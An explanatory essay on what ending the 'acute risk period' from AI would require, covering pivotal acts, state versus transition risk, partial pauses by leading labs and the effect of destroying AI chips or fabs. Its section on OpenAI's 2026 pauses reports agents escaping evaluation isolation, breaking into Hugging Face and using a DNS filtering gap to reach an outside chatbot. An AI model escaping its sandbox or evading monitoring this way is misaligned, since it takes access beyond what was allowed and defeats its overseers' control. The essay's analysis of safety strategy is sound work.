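# What Ending the Acute Risk Period from AI Would Require

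## What the acute risk period is and what would count as ending it

In AI safety, the acute risk period is the time during which someone who works out how to build superhuman AI could soon destroy the world with it. Superhuman AI here means a system that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, including science and engineering. Alignment is the problem of making such a system reliably do what its builders intend, without harmful side effects. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes several million deaths as catastrophic and reserves "existential" for threats to humanity's long-term potential.

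The acute risk period does not end when one developer builds a safe superhuman AI, because a careless rival could still build a dangerous one months later. People who take the danger seriously have therefore looked for the least dangerous further act that would protect the world from everyone else's AI. Their proposals range from treaties to using an early, powerful AI against rival projects. Much of the disagreement about these proposals is over what "end" means, including whether the period must end for everybody or only for the leading companies, and whether it must end for five years or permanently.

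### MIRI's chain of 2017

The phrase "acute risk period" comes from MIRI (2017), a fundraising and strategy post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. Its staff worked backwards from the outcome they wanted, asking at each step what would most likely have led there, until they reached something people could do at the time.

The ultimate goal is a good long-run future for all sentient beings. MIRI thought that nobody could yet say much about what that future would look like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one idea of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. So humanity first needs a stable period, when nobody can destroy the world with AI and people have time to develop the judgement and knowledge to settle long-run questions. Reaching that period requires ending the acute risk period, because people who face a serious chance of catastrophe within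 a few decades have to act under time pressure, and MIRI expected irreversible decisions made under that pressure to go very badly.

MIRI expected that ending the acute risk period would require a new technology, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad rather than specialised abilities, would arrive before any other technology that could do the job. It thought that if early AGI could be used safely at all, its developers could give it just the few concrete science and engineering tasks needed to end the danger. The most important step here is building a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities those tasks require. MIRI wanted this system to be built by a project with strong security, trustworthy command and enough of a lead over its rivals to spend a long time on safety, but believed in 2017 that no such project existed.

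*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, later corrected two misreadings. Some readers had taken the chain for MIRI's own plan, but it described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. Others had read "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned" and thought MIRI was recommending a weak system as a substitute for careful safety work. Bensinger wanted both careful safety work and minimal capabilities. A good design should fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than intended, and limiting its capabilities helps further because each one that developers have to align adds difficulty and new points of failure.

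The chain remains a sketch. MIRI promised more detail, but a reader who asked for it was told that some of the topics were sensitive and that several attempts to word them had failed. The post predicts that AGI would come before every alternative but offers little argument for this. MIRI also did not say how long the stable period would be or how safe the world would have to be before it could begin.

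### Pivotal acts

People around MIRI called an action big enough to end the acute risk period a "pivotal act". *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site where MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky set out ideas about alignment, defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The billion-year timescale is meant to exclude actions that merely help. "Pivotal" once covered disasters too, but by late 2021 researchers had narrowed it to good events because they wanted a word for actions that would secure a good outcome.

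Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red if they turn out well and black if they turn out badly. Every other card is some lesser AI, such as a chess program or a trading system. Dealing continues until an ace appears or some card stops it, so drawing many lesser cards first does not decide the outcome. A joker that permanently kept aces from being drawn would matter enormously, though it might not be good. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the dealing would continue. A card that improved the odds of red only slightly, from 50% to 51%, would be well worth having, but Arbital does not call it pivotal, and slowing the deal by 1% would not count at all.

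In this picture, dealing more slowly doesn't change the chance that the first ace is red, which depends only on the mix of aces in the deck. If three aces in ten are red, the chance is 30% at any speed. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to change the mix, for instance by solving alignment, and much of the argument about pauses is about whether anyone would.

Arbital's examples show roughly where the line falls:

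| Potential pivotal acts | Borderline | Not significant enough |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than anyone unenhanced | A unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies | Curing cancer |
| A limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, or that copies human minds into fast-running software | A widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to the equivalent of IQ 120 | Proving the Riemann hypothesis |
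| A limited AI that designs nanotechnology, if this gives its operators a direct route to another item in this column | | Making a billion dollars on the stock market |

World government is a surprising entry for the middle column, because lasting safety might seem to depend heavily on something like it. Arbital accepts more short-lived acts than its definition suggests. It accepts a limited AI that stops hostile superintelligences "only temporarily", and even treats this as the nicer case, provided the collateral damage is acceptable. This doesn't contradict the billion years, because a ten-year stop can have a permanent effect if people use the time to get alignment right.

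Many people have used "pivotal act" more loosely, often to mean shutting down all rival AI projects. Raemon objected to this kind of stretching in a June 2022 post, *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place. The post argued against using the term for anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a six-year delay is enough if there is a second plan that will succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, but that without such a plan, the delay has to last long enough to find one.

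Another commenter wanted to drop the term "pivotal act", arguing that it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and tempts people towards heroics. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence. Heroic firefighters may occasionally save the plant, but most of its safety comes from those other measures. The commenter also challenged defenders of the term to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

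*Continuity Assumptions* generalises the complaint. Researchers who expect a sudden jump in AI abilities tend to sort everything into before and after the jump, with "weak acts" on one side and "pivotal acts" on the other. Those who expect steep but continuous change also expect intermediate systems, moderately general or still bad at deception, from which developers can learn before everything is at stake. The post does not treat continuity as a guarantee of safety. In the discussion below it, a critic imagined a system that went from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours, which would be technically continuous but of little help. The reply was that a developer monitoring the training could halt it partway, which assumes that someone is monitoring it and that competitors leave room to stop.

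Defenders of the term answered the objection under Raemon's post by saying that superhuman AI is new, so the lack of precedents proves little, and that many helpful measures may never add up to leaving the acute risk period. Arbital gives another reason to keep the definition strict. If a funder offers grants for AI safety, applicants will find it easier to write about unemployed truck drivers than about controlling something smarter than themselves, and they can always supply a connection: unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are worse at preventing an arms race. Almost anything can be made relevant this way, so Arbital's test is whether an act changes the outcome directly or only adds a little to a large pool with many other inputs.

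According to Arbital, this kind of sorting would be unnecessary if people could put solid numbers on each intervention's effect, which seems to concede a fair part of the objection. The danger comes in degrees, and a measure that removed nine tenths of it would be very valuable even if the acute risk period continued. But someone still has to ask whether the measures together would end the period, and the strict definition makes that question harder to avoid.

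### Transition risk and state risk

How long an act has to hold depends on the kind of risk AI poses. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished "state risks", which come from being in a certain condition, from "step risks", which come from moving into a new one. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that later writers also use "state risk", but that the philosopher Toby Ord prefers "transition risk" to "step risk".

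EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as its example of a state risk. Without a defence, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029, and the total risk keeps growing for as long as Earth stays exposed. A transition risk arises during a transition and does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example.

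A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let *p* be the chance that the transition to superhuman AI ends in catastrophe, and let *h* be the hazard rate afterwards, meaning the chance of catastrophe in each year given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving the transition and the following *n* years is

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and *h* is zero, the chance of survival is 80% after a century and still 80% after a million years. If *h* is instead 1% a year, the chance falls to 29% after one century and about 0.5% after five. Greater care during the transition cannot make up for a hazard that persists.

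Several authors treat AI risk as mostly confined to the transition to superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that total existential risk would probably stop rising soon after the first superintelligence, because either the catastrophe would have happened or the superintelligence could prevent all later ones. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting, judged by the interests of people who already exist. Accepting such chances would look much less attractive if the risk recurred every year.

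A superintelligence could prevent later catastrophes if its owners gave it that job and the power to carry it out, but they might not. If they only had a well-behaved superintelligence write software for paying customers, everybody else would still be free to build a dangerous one, and cheaper chips and better methods might make that easier each year. Nuclear weapons are an uncomfortable precedent, because their invention was a single transition that left a danger every later generation has had to manage.

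So permanent protection is necessary only if AI risk is partly a state risk. If the danger disappears once the world has made the transition safely, temporary protection is enough, provided it lasts until then. If the ability to build a world-destroying AI persists, something has to keep *h* close to zero for as long as that ability exists. The hope that humanity will pass through a single dangerous period and then reach safety is older than the AI debate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner attribute this "time of perils" idea to Derek Parfit, Carl Sagan and Ord, among others. Ord calls the safe condition that follows "existential security".

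Waiting also carries risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that a delay gives researchers more time for alignment while other dangers, natural and human-made, accumulate. If those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, a fifty-year delay adds nearly 5%. The delay then reduces total risk only if the extra work lowers a 20% transition risk to below about 16%.

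### Six tests for a sufficient act

A sufficient act is one that ends the acute risk period by the standard being applied. The standards differ mainly on six questions, which are named here for convenience. The names are not established terms in the field.

| Test | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Does the act stop every actor who could build dangerous AI, or only some? | A ban binds companies and leaves a military programme running |
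| Duration | How long does the act hold, and is that long enough? | A stop lasts two years when alignment needs ten |
| Rebuilding | Does it still hold when people replace destroyed capacity, or need less of it? | Better algorithms make a small surviving computer cluster sufficient |
| Defection | Does it hold if a party breaks the restriction, openly or in secret? | One signatory trains a system in a hidden data centre |
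| Backlash | Does it hold against resistance, retaliation or seizure by those it affects? | A government seizes the AI that was enforcing the stop |
| Exit | Can the restriction end safely, and will the time gained be enough to get there? | A pause expires with alignment no further along |

Reach leaves the least room for error, since a single actor left out can cause the whole catastrophe. Those left out may not be careful, even with access to good safety techniques. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, self-interested people have reason to accept even worse odds, although they want to stay alive, so wider access to safety techniques can fail to lower the overall danger.

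How long an act delays the risk matters little until someone has explained how the delay could safely end. Six years is ample if there is a five-year plan for alignment, but useless without a plan. An act can also pass a test in part, by reaching nearly every actor or by surviving small violations but not large ones. This partly answers the objection that the tests impose sharp lines where none exist.

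### Why stricter standards call for more capable AI

MIRI's advice was to build an AI with the bare minimum of capabilities for ending the acute risk period. How much that is depends on which tests a person insists the act must pass. Of the acts that pass them all, the one that needs the least AI capability sets the minimum. Adding a test can only rule out acts, so the minimum stays the same if that act also passes the new test, and otherwise rises.

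Suppose three acts would each stop every rival. The first requires an AI at capability level 3 and stops them for one year, the second requires level 5 and stops them for ten years, and the third requires level 9 and stops them indefinitely. Someone who asks only that an act stop every rival can settle for level 3. Someone who also wants the stop to last until alignment is solved, and expects that to take eight years, needs level 5. Someone who insists on permanence needs level 9. If a further test rules out all three acts, *S* is empty and no AI is capable enough.

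If the standard for ending the acute risk period is too lax, developers take the risk of a drastic act and the period continues anyway. A standard that is too strict requires them to align a more powerful system, with more points of failure, while they have little experience with such systems, so the attempt to end the danger could itself cause a catastrophe.

The same reasoning applies to any other single measure of difficulty, such as the money, bloodshed or political agreement required, but the easiest act by one measure may be among the hardest by another. A treaty, for example, might need no superhuman AI but an almost unheard-of degree of cooperation between governments. Acts may also work only in combination. A short halt to AI development and a crash programme of alignment research might each fail alone but succeed together, so anyone who compares acts only one at a time may conclude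 that the world needs a more powerful AI than it does.

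## Stopping only the leading developers

A stop that covers only the leading companies fails the reach test if somebody outside it can later build what they would have built. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that others would soon be able to. He thought that destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI, would keep Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later, but that milder measures, such as setting an AI loose on Twitter to argue for good science, would not. If someone stopped Facebook's laboratory specifically, he expected "some eager open-source collaborative" to destroy the world a year later.

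Yudkowsky argues for the six months and the year on the grounds that GPUs are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He did not derive either figure from data. *AGI Ruin* also predicts that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well, or about one more every five months.

### Twenty developers

Suppose that 20 developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. These numbers are invented to show how the risk grows with the number of developers. The chance that none of the 20 causes a catastrophe in a given year is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the yearly risk is about 33%. Stopping three of them leaves 17 and a yearly risk of 1 − 0.98¹⁷, or about 29%. Over five years, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 87% to 82%. To get the yearly risk below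 10%, someone would have to stop 15 of the 20.

Equal chances are unrealistic, since the danger comes from capability and the leaders have the most capable systems. Suppose instead that the three leaders carry a risk of 11.5% each and the other 17 developers carry 0.2% each. The total is still 33%, but stopping the leaders cuts it to about 3%. However, the followers keep advancing, and once three of them reach the position the leaders held, the total returns to about 33%.

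| Yearly risk of catastrophe | All 20 active | Three leaders stopped | Three followers catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for each developer | 33% | 29% | 29% |
| 11.5% for each leader, 0.2% for each of the others | 33% | 3% | 33% |

The followers might even be more dangerous than the leaders were at the same level of capability. Safety work takes money and computing power. OpenAI estimates that its newest monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. A smaller developer that is short of chips has a reason to skip this kind of safety work.

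The assumption that the developers' risks are independent is also doubtful, because developers use similar methods and a flaw that makes one company's AI dangerous is likely to turn up in another's. This correlation lowers the total risk but makes stopping a few developers even less useful. In the extreme case, where all 20 would succeed or fail together, the yearly risk is 2% whether there are 20 developers or 17.

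### How far behind the followers are

The gap between the leading AI companies can close in days. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174 on it, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's lead equaled about four months of progress at that rate. Eight days after the release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2.

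Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the frontier, and the best of them are Chinese. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average. In August 2025 it found that the best models that could run on a single high-end gaming card matched the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. Both estimates are more than a year old, so they are only a rough guide to today's gaps.

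These figures compare only published models. Companies also have internal ones, such as the research system mainly responsible for OpenAI's worst security incident of 2026, which OpenAI did not plan to release, so the real lead may be longer than the public one. Running a model is also much easier than training it. Someone with a gaming card can run last year's frontier AI at home but can't build next year's there. The consumer lag therefore measures how fast abilities spread to users, and new developers appear more slowly than that. However, nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

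Six months can sound too short to matter, but AI changes a lot in that time. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over six months that is growth by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2.

The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. At this rate they would reach about 85 hours six months later, going from three days of skilled work to two weeks. A six-month delay would give safety researchers that much more time with the weaker systems, which are presumably easier to study and contain, but the stronger ones would still arrive afterward.

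### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI twice stopped part of its own development in 2026. In July, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. The pause was already over, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, a forthcoming model with strong hacking abilities. Smaller training runs continued.

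Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI set out the safeguards for Astra's release in *Path to Astra*. By September 11, the model was so popular that OpenAI had temporarily closed its $200 subscription to new customers to save computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1 and covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes the cause. An agent training on search tasks had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run.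 During the pause, it added blocks in two independent layers. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

Customers would hardly have noticed this pause. ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies build on OpenAI's models kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

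OpenAI's rivals mostly carried on. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But 北京商报 reported in late September that Anthropic had found similar problems, with three escapes in cybersecurity tests of its own models, and had responded by moving about 150 engineers to safety and reliability, freezing part of its training set-up and pausing non-essential training. Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, starting just as OpenAI's second pause was ending.

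At METR's doubling time, time horizons lengthen by about 9% in two weeks and about 7% in eleven days. OpenAI's pauses would have set it back by at most that much even if all its research had stopped, and much of it continued. Less than six weeks after the second pause, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 beat the earlier trend on Epoch's index, and OpenAI matched it within days. OpenAI paused to repair its own containment, and it seems to have made real improvements. But the pauses give little reason to think that one leading company can slow the frontier by stopping for a few weeks, even at what OpenAI called "great cost and delays to frontier research".

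### Stopping together

If one company's pause does so little, the natural next step is for the leading developers to stop together. Many of the people who build these systems would like that option. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They said the tools for pacing the whole frontier did not yet exist and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

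Siddiqui reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September. Altman publicly supported "pacing" a few days later. On November 30 the company proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show at each of a series of capability thresholds that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI argued that a laboratory holding back on its own can lose ground to competitors, and that common rules would let each laboratory know what its rivals had to do. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass its monitoring check.

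On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

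The suit may fail, but it points to a problem with voluntary restraint: a pause might do more good as more competitors coordinate, but their legal risk also grows. This kind of claim is hard to bring against a company that pauses alone, because it has made no agreement with anyone. Governments could remove much of that risk or require the pause themselves, but President Donald Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

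Even if the leading developers stopped together, any developer that had not joined them could continue. The companies that volunteer to stop are also likely to be the more cautious ones, so a voluntary pause risks giving the lead to the least cautious. Preventing this would require rules that bind companies unwilling to stop, and agreements between states to cover those abroad.

### When a partial stop buys time

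The delay from a partial stop depends on how far behind the followers are and how fast they can move without the leaders. Suppose the leaders are on track to build a dangerous system *L* months before the nearest follower. If the leaders stop for *D* months and the follower continues at its usual pace, the first dangerous system arrives later by *D* or *L* months, whichever is smaller. With a three-month lag, even a ten-year stop delays it by only three months.

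Followers probably wouldn't keep up their pace if the leading developers stopped. They can now read the leaders' papers, hire their staff and see which approaches work before spending money on them. They can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. 日本時事新聞 lists unauthorised distillation among the abuses that OpenAI looks for after releasing a model. A lag of a few months may mostly reflect how quickly followers can copy the leaders, rather than how quickly they could make the same discoveries themselves.

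Suppose the leaders are a year from a dangerous system, the follower is six months behind, and the leaders stop indefinitely. The follower spends six months catching up. If it then progresses at half the leaders' speed, the last year of work takes it two years. The dangerous system arrives after 30 months instead of 12, a delay of 18 months. At the leaders' full speed, the delay would have been only six months. In this example, the follower's dependence on the leaders therefore adds more delay than its starting lag.

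To get the larger gain, the leaders would have to stop helping their followers as well as stop training. OpenAI's September pause left its products on the market, where rivals could still use them for research or try to distil them. Withdrawing those products would be far more expensive than halting some training runs, and it would not remove the open-weight models already in circulation, which can also help with AI research. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. As AI does more of the research, followers may depend less on the leading companies' staff and publications.

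The best argument for partial stops may be that they don't have to end the acute risk period by themselves. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees with Yudkowsky that no AI weak enough to be safe by default could protect the world from all other AIs. But Critch thinks many institutions and states could each contribute part of the protection, which would be safer than one institution attempting all of it. A halt by the leading companies could be one part, if it gave others time to arrange the rest. Eighteen months might be enough for some useful safety research or for negotiations already under way.

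A few weeks is enough time for smaller fixes. OpenAI closed a hole in its sandbox in eleven days, but in November it still held that alignment alone could not yet be relied on to prevent harm during research. The leading companies are the easiest developers to stop because they are few and well known. Stopping developers nobody has identified requires a method that works without knowing who they are, so some proposals target AI chips.

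## Destroying AI chips or the factories that make them

Training a frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so governments can monitor AI projects by tracking the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that relies on this. *Slowing Moore's Law* makes a similar argument about brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software). Emulation would need a great deal of cheap computing power, which depends on a few very costly chip factories, so governments could delay it by regulating the factories.

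Destroying the chips every developer needs would pass the reach test. The rebuilding test is harder to pass, since people can make new chips and learn to get more out of the ones that survive.

### Two thought experiments

In late 2021, during an online discussion of Yudkowsky's views on alignment, someone raised the idea of destroying every chip factory on Earth. The reply was that this would be a big event but not a pivotal one, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories or improved their algorithms enough to build AGI on the old chips. The world would then be in a different position than if the factories had survived, but not obviously a better one.

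Yudkowsky did count a more ambitious act as pivotal. An AI would build tiny machines that melt all large groups of GPUs and then prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. He wrote that this would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock".

Yudkowsky used this example to show roughly how powerful a pivotal act has to be and how far outside ordinary politics it has to go. He was not proposing it, and he chose an act he considered unrealistic so that nobody would think he was. It would require machines that roam the Earth's surface without harming people or vital infrastructure, and such machines would be extremely hard to align. He said he had an easier act in mind but did not name it.

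One reply defended the factory example. It argued that if AI were going to kill everyone in six months to two years, having ten years instead would give researchers 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment, which would surely count as pivotal.

Ten years would have to be long enough to solve alignment, however large it is compared with the original deadline. The ten-year figure is also an assumption in the reply, and a one-time act might gain less time than that.

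### How long a cut in computing power lasts

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose a dangerous system has just become possible, and someone then destroys enough chips to cut the computing power available for training it by a factor of *k*. Each year, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed *a*-fold, and the surviving stock of chips grows *b*-fold.

After *T* years, developers have *b*ᵀ/*k* of the original computing power and need only 1/*a*ᵀ of it. The system becomes possible again when these are equal, which happens when (*ab*)ᵀ = *k*. Taking logarithms gives

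*T* = ln *k* / (ln *a* + ln *b*).

If the act cuts computing power a thousandfold and the amount needed falls threefold a year, the delay is about 6.3 years if nobody makes new chips (*b* = 1) and about 3.9 years if the stock doubles every year (*b* = 2).

Destroying a larger share of the computing power adds surprisingly little time. With *a* = 3 and no new chips, destroying 90% gains 2.1 years, destroying 99% gains 4.2 and destroying 99.9% gains 6.3. Each further factor of ten adds the same 2.1 years but is probably harder to achieve than the last, because the remaining chips are the ones that were hardest to find.

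The relevant *k* is also that of the best-equipped survivor. A government that keeps one large data centre intact may have lost very little of the computing power it could have used for a single system, even if the world has lost 99.9% of its total. Developers can also train for longer. Extending a training run from three months to a year cuts the number of chips needed to a quarter. That takes about 15 months off the 6.3 years, or about six months after adding back the nine extra months of training.

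The formula assumes steady rates of progress and regrowth. Most importantly, it assumes that algorithms would improve as quickly after a huge loss of computing power as before it, which is doubtful.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how much less computing power a newer method needs to match an older result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019, the best methods could match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, with 44 times less computing power. The amount needed had therefore halved about every 16 months.

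Progress in language models seems to have been faster. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger scale. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold fall each year (1.8 to 5.3).

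In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the yearly factor had reached about four. He published no method for this estimate. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put many benchmarks on one scale, produced estimates higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

Earlier work had implied that algorithmic innovations made AI training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested important innovations by removing them from small models one at a time. These accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the paper estimated that other innovations contributed less than another factor of ten. Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows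 with scale. With this effect included, the paper could explain a 6,930-fold gain for large models, but progress for small models had been much slower.

These estimates imply very different delays after a thousandfold cut:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Delay with no new chips | Delay if the stock doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7-fold | 13.3 years | 5.7 years |
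| Ho and colleagues, language models | 2.8-fold | 6.6 years | 4.0 years |
| Amodei's guess for 2025 | 4-fold | 5.0 years | 3.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large models | 2.2-fold | 8.6 years | 4.6 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Under 1.5-fold | Over 16 years | Over 6 years |

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress matters a lot if nobody makes new chips, but much less if the stock doubles every year. In that case, even the slowest rate gives only about six years, so most of the extra time from slow algorithmic progress depends on keeping the factories shut.

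The figure for small models may be the best guide to a world that has lost most of its chips, because every project would be small. There are also other reasons to expect a slowdown. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and they could run far fewer. AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, and it needs chips too.

How much researchers can make up for missing computing power is an open question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four leading AI companies to test two versions of a model. They found that extra research effort could largely replace computing power in one version, but could hardly replace it in the other, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments.

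Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to them. That suggests a moderate shortage does not stop progress. But these developers have lost far less than 99.9% of their computing power, and they can learn from companies that have plenty.

If the cut slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the delay would rise from 6.3 years to 17 with no new chips, and from 3.9 years to 6.3 if chips doubled every year. However, all these estimates measure how quickly people catch up with results somebody has already achieved. They give little information about a system nobody has built yet, and they mostly leave out newer ways of improving a model after its initial training.

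### How long factories take to build

Chip factories usually take a few years to build. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that factories built around the world between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. In the United States, the average rose to 918 days in the 2010s. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later.

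All of these builders could draw on working suppliers and experienced engineers from other factories. If every advanced factory were destroyed at once, their owners would compete for the same equipment and staff, and some knowledge might be lost, so rebuilding could easily take much longer than three years. But governments in a hurry could waive the permits and budget limits that slow ordinary projects. Rebuilding could take ten years, but these building times give little reason to count on it.

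Destroying the factories would delay a dangerous system by less time than it takes to rebuild them, because existing chips would keep working. Suppose the system needs 30 times today's computing power, the amount needed falls threefold a year and the stock of chips normally doubles each year. The system would arrive in 1.9 years, or in 3.1 years if all chip production stopped but existing chips survived. Destroying every factory in the world would therefore delay it by about 14 months, and the first replacement factories might not be open when it arrived. Developers could shorten the delay by pooling chips that they now use for other things.

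Destroying only the chips would leave the factories able to replace them. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide more than half of the total. If factories kept producing at the previous year's rate, they would replace more than half of the lost computing power in a year and all of it in about 21 months. A model in which computing power starts at a thousandth of the original stock and doubles each year would greatly underestimate the speed of this recovery.

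The longer delays in the table require destroying the existing chips and also keeping the factories from supplying new ones. An actor who blocks new supply for six years is already carrying out continuing prevention.

### Substitutes and disguises

Ordinary processors, the kind that run laptops and most servers, can also train an AI, but more slowly than GPUs. One participant in a later discussion of melting GPUs put the difference at about 20-fold. Better algorithms would make up for a 20-fold slowdown in 5.8 years if they improved at the rate Hernandez and Brown found, or in 2.9 years at the rate Ho and colleagues found.

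The person who gave the 20-fold figure thought it would really take decades. Ordinary processors are improving slowly, and researchers limited to them would train fewer models and so learn less each year. Chip designers would also find it harder to work out what to improve. The most successful AI methods are those that suit GPUs, and attempts to find equally good ones for ordinary processors had not gone well. Someone else pointed out that ordinary processors can run models that were state of the art less than ten years ago, but running a finished model is far easier than training one.

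A ban also needs a definition of the forbidden chip, and designers could work around it by learning which features the enforcer looks for and building an AI chip that passes as an ordinary processor. Developers could also spread the work over many small machines, as the SETI@home project did when it used volunteers' home computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. Training an AI that way is awkward because the machines have to exchange much more data, but a limit on the power of each computer would not prevent it.

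An enforcer could respond by broadening the definition of what to destroy, which would remove more ways around the rule but disrupt more of the economy. At the extreme, destroying every computer would certainly stop AI development, but it would also wreck the supply chains and other systems that keep people alive. A single act of destruction requires settling the definition before anyone has tried to evade it. An enforcer who stays in control can start with a narrower definition and change it when somebody finds a gap. This was the main answer to worries about substitutes and disguises, since anyone able to melt the world's GPUs could also take further action.

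### What continuing prevention has to do

Under the delay formula, a restriction holds indefinitely only if *ab* is at most 1. Permanently closing every chip factory sets *b* to 1, which is not enough if algorithms keep improving. With *a* = 3, the enforcer would have to cut the permitted computing power by two thirds every year. A limit of 1,000 chips would fall to one chip in a little over six years, and would then have to keep falling.

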